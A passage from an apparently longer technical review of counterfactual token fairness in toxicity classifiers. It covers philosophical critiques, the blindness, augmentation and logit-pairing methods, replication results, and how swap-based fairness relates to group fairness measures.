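For Kohler-Hausmann, discrimination is therefore a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, like "cowardly". A shopkeeper who charges people with freckles more is being arbitrary, but charging Black customers more is discrimination because of what being Black means in that society and because treating people worse on that basis is wrong. On this account, experiments with matched résumés don't isolate an effect of race by itself, but they still provide evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with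 matching qualifications deserve the same treatment.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, bring the objection to algorithms, including the definition of counterfactual fairness by Kusner and colleagues on which CTF draws. They ask what a program changes when it sets a person's race to another value, and they consider three views of race:

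- If race is a biological attribute, a program could change it on its own, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated.
- If races do not exist at all, there is nothing to change.
- If race is a product of history and power, a program can't separate it from the circumstances that give it meaning.

Kusner and colleagues had suggested that researchers could vary how others perceive a person's race instead. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that researchers would still have to say what race is, because otherwise nobody knows what others are perceiving. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) similarly argues that a meaningful debate about fair algorithms must begin with an account of the groups involved.

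They also question the idea of a similar world. In one influential philosophical account, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" is true if she receives the loan in the possible worlds most like ours in which she isn't Latina. But people can rank possible worlds by similarity in many ways, and whether the statement is true can depend on the ranking. This matters for the likelihood filter because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe the counterfactuals they keep as the "closest possible worlds". GPT-2 provides one ranking, based on what people tended to write in its training text. Choosing that ranking over another is a judgement that the formula doesn't justify.

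Kasirzadeh and Smart give developers a list of questions to answer before using counterfactual methods, rather than calling for a ban. The questions include which view of a social category the developers have adopted, how they decided what counts as similar, and whether their choices could harm the people they want to protect.

Researchers still disagree about causal models of racial discrimination against people, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites both critics and defenders of these models. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving race, and they commonly equate that effect with discrimination in the legal sense of "disparate treatment".

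### Editing a text instead of a person

Garg and colleagues answered Kohler-Hausmann's argument in their original paper. They wrote that the intervention is well defined because their method changes identity terms in a text, not the identities of individuals.

The reply works as a defence of the measurement, because the classifier gives the two scores whichever view of social groups is right. A word swap also has an advantage over experiments with live applicants, because the two versions of a comment differ only in the swapped words, while applicants may also differ in manner or confidence in ways the researcher can't see.

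But Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies even when the change is possible. Putting a different name on a résumé is also a text edit, and the argument about the diploma applies to it in full. When the group changes in "I don't feel safe when ... board my flight", the other words stay the same but their meaning changes, as the diploma's does. The swap is well defined as an operation on words, but that doesn't guarantee that it changes only the group a sentence is about.

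The reply therefore supports the claim that a classifier is sensitive to a word, but not that the sensitivity is unfair. Calling it unfair requires a judgement that the two sentences deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues accept this in effect when they limit the fairness requirement to symmetric pairs. Hardly anyone would dispute that "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" deserve the same score, so scores of 0.98 and 0.02 are strong evidence of unfairness, much as the résumé experiments are. For the sentence about the flight, the tester has to argue whether the two versions deserve the same score before the difference in scores can count for or against the classifier.

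## What a low score can hide: training for it, accuracy and group fairness

Even when everybody agrees that two sentences deserve the same score, a classifier can give them the same score for a bad reason. If it scores every comment at 0.1, its CTF gap is zero, it satisfies the formal definition at any tolerance, and no swap flips a label, but it can't distinguish death threats from harmless comments.

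Accuracy doesn't always reveal such a classifier. In Dixon and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia comments, 9.6% were toxic, so a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would be right 90.4% of the time. It would also satisfy equality of odds, because for every group it would miss all the toxic comments and clear all the non-toxic ones. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) point out that their own measure has a similar weakness, because differences in true positive rates are zero for a model that detects nothing.

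A better check is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A classifier that gives every comment the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

A partial version of the same problem may not show up in the AUC. Halving every score halves the CTF gap, from 0.468 to 0.234 for the five "Some people are ..." sentences. The AUC stays the same because the comments stay in the same order, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would label almost nothing toxic. A tester therefore also needs to know what share of toxic comments the classifier detects at the threshold in use.

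### Three ways to train for a lower gap

Garg and colleagues tried three methods of making a classifier less sensitive to identity terms. All three need a list of the terms in advance.

*Blindness* replaces every listed term with one placeholder before the text reaches the network. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so the gap for single-word swaps is always zero. The placeholder still shows that the comment names a group, but not which one. The network therefore can't score "That's so gay" higher than "That's so straight". Its scores can still depend on words associated with a group, such as "church".

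*Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, and gives each copy the same label as its original. If "gay" appears mostly in toxic comments, this adds toxic comments containing "straight" and "Muslim" and harmless ones containing "gay", so "gay" becomes a weaker clue to the label. But some labels no longer fit after the swap. For example, "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight", which enters the training data as a toxic comment.

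*Counterfactual logit pairing* (CLP) changes what the network minimises during training:

total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|, with both sums over all training comments

J is the ordinary loss, which is large when the score, f(x), is far from the human label, y. The second term is the average difference in logits between a comment and its counterfactuals. To save computation, the program draws only one random counterfactual per comment, replacing every listed term in the comment. The weight λ sets how much equal logits count relative to matching the human labels. With λ = 0, the network trains as usual.

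A small example shows how much λ matters. Suppose the training data consist only of "That's so gay", labelled toxic, and "That's so straight", labelled non-toxic, and each is the other's only counterfactual. If their logits are t and −t, the total loss is:

2 ln(1 + e^(−t)) + 4λt

As the logits move apart, the first part falls and the second part rises. When λ is below 0.25, the total is lowest where 1 / (1 + e^t) = 2λ. With λ = 0.05, this gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the network keeps the correct distinction. When λ is 0.25 or more, the total is lowest at t = 0, and both sentences score 0.5. Garg and colleagues used values of 0.05, 1 and 5, and the last two are far above the threshold in this example. The threshold will differ for real training data, which contain many other comments.

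They also trained a version that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They did not want to force equal scores on asymmetric counterfactuals, which they expected to find mostly among toxic comments.

### Gaps on listed and unlisted words

Garg and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, an older design that detects short patterns of words. They trained ten networks for each method on the roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged the results. They measured the gaps on a private collection of comments from another forum. The list used in training included the 35 main terms but not the held-out terms, so results on the held-out terms show whether a method also helps with words outside the list.

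| Method | Non-toxic, 35 terms | Non-toxic, held-out terms | Toxic, 35 terms | Toxic, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
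| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.068 |

On non-toxic comments, CLP with λ = 5 removed about 99% of the gap for the 35 terms but only about 16% for the held-out terms. Blindness barely changed the gap for the held-out terms, and the version of CLP restricted to non-toxic comments slightly widened it. The results don't include the spread across the ten networks, so some of the small differences in the held-out columns may be due to chance.

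Augmentation was the weakest method. It barely changed the gap on non-toxic comments, and it raised the gap on non-toxic template sentences from 0.180 to 0.226.

If a tester uses the developer's word list, the classifier may look much fairer than it is for people who write about groups not on the list. Dorner and colleagues' cross-test supports this, since a classifier did well on pairs from its own training list and worse on pairs made by another method.

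### Equal at what level?

Without correction, the five "Some people are ..." sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.98. The retrained networks' scores for them show how differently two methods can reach a small gap:

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

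The blind network gives the first four sentences the same score, 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it labels all four toxic. The uncorrected network labels only one of these harmless sentences toxic. Blindness reduces the gap between "gay" and "straight" to zero by treating straight people as badly as gay people, which helps nobody. The CLP network also scores the sentences about equally, but low enough to leave all of them on the site.

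The placeholder seems to have taken on some of the toxicity of the words it replaced. Alone, it scored 0.54, while single identity terms averaged 0.12 in the CLP network. "Christian" was a held-out term, so the placeholder didn't replace it, and the blind network scored that sentence 0.16. The blind network's gap over all five sentences is therefore 0.18, compared with 0.004 for CLP.

These are only five sentences. Across all the forum comments, the methods that reduced the gap, including blindness, correctly recognised more of the non-toxic comments that name groups than the uncorrected network did.

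### The cost in missed abuse

Training for fairness barely changed overall AUC, which was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method on the public Wikipedia test set. But few Wikipedia comments name a group ("gay" appeared in only 0.5% of those that Dixon and colleagues counted), so a network can get much worse at judging such comments with hardly any effect on overall AUC.

Garg and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on comments containing one of the 35 terms, using a threshold of 0.5. The methods that reduced the gap correctly identified more of the non-toxic comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

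To find out why, they compared the CLP network with λ = 5 to the uncorrected one on toxic comments that named a group. CLP missed 83 comments that the uncorrected network caught, but it also caught 20 that the uncorrected network missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that the comments were toxic because of the particular group they named.

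They conclude that asymmetric counterfactuals explain "a large chunk" of the loss. A network that has learned to ignore group names can't detect an insult that depends on one. But such insults make up only about a third of the 83. The other 56 should have counted as toxic whichever group they named, and CLP missed them too. The uncorrected network may have caught some of these only because of the group name. If the word "gay" raised a mild insult's score above 0.5, removing that effect would leave the insult undetected. A site could catch some of them by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false alarms.

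Restricting CLP to non-toxic comments was meant to protect the asymmetric cases, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Garg and colleagues traced this to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The average cosine similarity between pairs of identity terms was 0.25 in the uncorrected network, 0.87 after CLP with λ = 5, and still 0.81 when CLP with the same λ was applied only to non-toxic comments. The network uses the same list of numbers for "gay" in every comment, so training that makes "gay" and "straight" nearly identical in harmless comments also makes them nearly identical in insults.

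This may also help explain why the gap on stereotypes fell even when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used their likelihood filter to exempt some pairs from the CLP penalty.

### A near-constant classifier at Carleton College

Students at Carleton College in Minnesota repeated the experiment and got a classifier close to the useless one described at the start. Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, trained convolutional networks on the same Wikipedia comments. The original evaluation data were private, so they used Civil Comments instead, as the original researchers had recommended. Their gaps for non-toxic text were:

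| Method | Comments, training terms | Comments, held-out terms | Templates, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.239 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.041 |

The general pattern matches the original. Blindness again did not reduce the gap for held-out terms, and CLP again reduced the gap but led to more missed toxic comments. On training terms, CLP removed 69% of the gap on comments, down from 99% in the original, and augmentation removed 63%, up from 9%.

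The augmentation results may differ because of the number of counterfactuals added. Zeng and colleagues added every possible counterfactual of each comment, and the original paper doesn't specify how many were added. When Zeng and colleagues added only one random counterfactual per comment, the gap was 0.056, a small improvement like the one in the original experiment.

In Zeng and colleagues' replication, CLP with λ = 5 appeared to do much better on held-out terms than in the original study, reducing the gap from 0.175 to 0.035. But they report that the network did so "trivially", by predicting that most comments were non-toxic. A network that gives nearly every comment a low score has a small gap for any word, including held-out terms. A small gap on those terms is therefore evidence of fairness only if the classifier still detects abuse.

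Its scores for the five example sentences were all between 0.060 and 0.065. Those scores are correct, so the problem couldn't be seen from these sentences alone. The problem appeared in the true positive rate, which fell much more steeply as λ increased than in the original experiment.

The researchers attribute the steeper fall to their evaluation data. Classifiers often do badly on Civil Comments when the training data names different groups from the test data, and these networks were also trained on comments from a different site. The same λ can therefore be tolerable on one forum but too large on another.

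The replication also shows how much depends on which words are on the list. According to the project's web page, *Replication of Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, "gay" was one of the held-out terms this time. After blindness training, "Some people are gay" scored 0.998, slightly higher than the 0.987 it scored without any correction.

### Equal scores and equal error rates

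A classifier can satisfy CTF and fail equality of odds completely, or the reverse. Garg and colleagues explain this with two groups that people mention in entirely different contexts. Imagine a forum with only four comments and two classifiers:

| Comment | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier A after swap | Classifier B, before and after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Christians sing carols" | non-toxic | non-toxic | toxic | non-toxic |
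| "Christians are idiots" | toxic | toxic | non-toxic | toxic |
| "Muslims fast in Ramadan" | non-toxic | non-toxic | toxic | toxic |
| "Muslims are fools" | toxic | toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic |

Classifier A labels every real comment correctly, so it satisfies equality of odds, yet each label flips when "Christians" and "Muslims" are swapped. Equality of odds doesn't cover the swapped comments because it is measured only on real ones. Classifier B ignores the name of the group, so its labels never flip. But it is right about every comment on Christians and wrong about every comment on Muslims, because it misjudges the words that appear beside "Muslims".

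*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) describes a model similar to classifier B, in a study of about 400,000 online biographies. The model predicts a person's occupation by adding up a weight for each word. When the researchers set the weights of the listed gender words, such as "she" and "his", to zero, swapping those words no longer affected the model's output. For most of the 28 occupations, the model still recognised the occupation more accurately for one gender than the other, because other words in the biographies differ between men and women.

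The two kinds of measure also came apart in the toxicity experiment. Garg and colleagues calculated the true negative rate (TNR) and true positive rate (TPR) for comments containing each of the terms, then averaged the absolute differences over all pairs of terms:

| Method | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.083 | 0.065 |
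| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Blindness and strong CLP roughly halved the differences between groups in false alarms but increased the differences in detected abuse by 27% to 39%. A plausible reason is that insults that depend on the group named are more common for some groups than for others, so a network that ignores group names misses more of the abuse against those groups. CLP with λ = 0.05 was the only version that reduced both differences as well as the CTF gap. It removed only half of the CTF gap, though, so a developer who chose λ by that gap alone would have picked λ = 5 instead.

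In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, reclaimed slurs show the effect of separate contexts in current language models. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. A swap test on shared sentences would miss those eight errors, even though they affect real users.

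### When one implies the other

If every group appears in exactly the same contexts with the same correct labels, as in a template test, a classifier without flips also satisfies equality of odds. It makes the same decisions about each group's sentences, so its error rates are equal across groups. A classifier with equal error rates could still have flips, for example if it missed one insult about Christians and a different one about Muslims.

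Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, looked for more general conditions. They studied predictions about people, using counterfactual fairness in the full sense, where changing a person's group also changes everything the group causes. They found that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equality of odds when the group and the correct label are related only because both affect who ends up in the data. In their example, a hospital has lab results mainly for patients who are ill or well off, so illness and wealth are correlated among the tested patients even if neither causes the other. Under other sources of bias, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to other group measures. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, for instance, it is equivalent to demographic parity, which requires the same share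 of positive predictions for every group.

The result assumes that nothing influences both the group and the rest of the data. That is reasonable when the group is a person's race, which is fixed at birth, but much less so when it is the group named in a comment. Someone writing about Ramadan is likely to use both "Muslims" and "fast", so the topic influences the group named and the other words, but a CTF swap changes only the group named.

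*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* tested what happens when this assumption fails. The researchers used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs and had human annotators remove the bad edits. They then trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. One training method, counterfactual pairing, penalises different outputs for the two versions of a photograph, much as CLP does for text. It reduced flips from 10.3% to 2.5%, but among people with the same true hair colour, the difference between how the network classified men and women grew from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. On a second collection, where networks had to recognise smiles, the method reduced flips from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the group difference rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

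The researchers trace this to features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. Under their causal model, a counterfactually fair classifier has a limit on its group difference:

group difference ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|, summed over X_Y

Here Y is the correct label and Ŷ is the predicted label. X_Y is the part of the image that shows the label (hair colour), and X_G and X_G′ are two versions of the correlated feature (long and short hair). The right-hand side is the largest change in the prediction that altering hair length can produce, averaged over people with the same label. The group difference is therefore zero if hair length doesn't affect the prediction, and can be large if hair length has a large effect.

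Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. Changing the hair length flipped 15.3% of the ordinary network's predictions and 20.4% of the paired network's, so the paired network apparently relied more on hair length once it could no longer use sex. The researchers then averaged the ordinary network's outputs for the two versions of each photograph and trained a third network to match that average on both versions. Its flip rate was 4.4% for sex and 10.9% for hair length, and its group difference was only 13.2 points, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

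In text, words such as "church", "mosque" and "Ramadan" could have the same role as hair length in the image study. CLP discourages a network from using "Muslim" as a clue to toxicity, but not from using "mosque". The image study doesn't show that this happens in toxicity classifiers, but a developer can check by comparing error rates on real comments before and after training.

### Tests on newer networks

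Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have replaced convolutional networks in most text classification. Chen and colleagues trained one, BERT, on comments about women or men and measured two gender differences in the share of toxic comments it detected. The group difference is the share detected among real toxic comments about women minus the share among those about men. The swap difference is the same calculation for the female and male versions of the same toxic comments. Both are in percentage points, and a positive number means that BERT detected more of the toxic comments about women.

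| Training | Group difference | Swap difference |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.77 | +2.33 |
| Augmentation | −2.62 | +0.36 |
| Reweighting | +2.09 | +4.92 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | +0.56 | +1.08 |

Without correction, the two measures show bias in opposite directions. The network missed more of the real abuse that mentioned women, yet changing a comment from male to female made detection more likely. This can happen if abuse about women more often takes forms that the network is worse at recognising. Augmentation nearly removed the swap difference but left the group difference almost unchanged. Reweighting, which gives some training comments more influence to balance the groups and labels, reversed the group difference and doubled the swap difference. Combining the methods reduced both differences. The group differences varied by up to about two points between training runs,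 so the exact figures are uncertain.

The results for biographies were more consistent. Augmentation cut BERT's typical swap difference from 1.46 to 0.14 points but its group difference only from 7.47 to 6.49. Adding reweighting lowered the group difference to 4.60 with no loss of accuracy. Augmentation was much more effective here than in the 2018 experiment, at least for gender, but it mainly reduced the swap difference, which is the measure that most resembles augmentation itself.

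Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained networks to keep the same prediction when a word is replaced with a similar one, and then measured group fairness. They scored this by adding up how far each group's true positive and false positive rates were from the overall rates, so a lower score is better.

| Network | Training | Group fairness score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.508 | 0.957 |
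| Convolutional | robust to similar words | 0.184 | 0.913 |
| Convolutional | the same, plus gender swaps | 0.237 | 0.947 |
| BERT | ordinary | 0.553 | 0.914 |
| BERT | robust to similar words | 0.286 | 0.918 |
| BERT | the same, plus gender swaps | 0.347 | 0.968 |

Robustness to similar words improved the group score considerably in both networks, but adding gender swaps made the improvement smaller. The researchers suggest the improvement shrank because the added pairs covered only men and women, while the test also included sexual orientation and other genders.

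The convolutional network's result may partly reflect the constant-classifier problem. The false positive part of its score fell from 0.197 to 0.005, as one would expect if it had almost stopped labelling comments toxic. The paper gives only the differences between rates, so this remains a suspicion. BERT's result looks sounder because a substantial difference in false positives remained. The study didn't measure CTF, so neither result is direct evidence about it.

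A combined figure can also hide a decline in one of its parts. When Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch transformer on four sets of counterfactuals, its predictions became more consistent on non-toxic phrases but less consistent on toxic ones. Yet their measure of equality of odds improved every time, falling from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36. Differences in context between groups can't explain the discrepancy, because every group appeared in the same phrases. The equality of odds measure is usually the larger of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates. If they calculated it that way, it fell because training nearly removed the larger difference, which was on non-toxic phrases, and the score didn't show that the other had grown.

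Models that were not trained specifically for the task can also combine high accuracy and few flips with a consistent bias. Hy4 Preview, one of the four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had a balanced accuracy of 0.959, but its label changed with the group named in 10.5% of the hateful templates. If a single group's label differed from the rest each time, only 6 of the 21 possible pairs in each of those templates would differ, giving a flip rate of about 3% over all pairs from the hateful templates.

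Most of those flips concerned women. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful. The model also had to explain each label. In 22 of the 30 templates that the researchers analysed, it explained the missed sentence by denying that women were the target or describing the hostility as personal, but cited the other group's protected status when explaining that group's version.

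Telling the model that sex is a protected characteristic made little difference. When the prompt included the test set's own definition of hate speech, the excess for women was 6.7 points, but the change could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and the excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.
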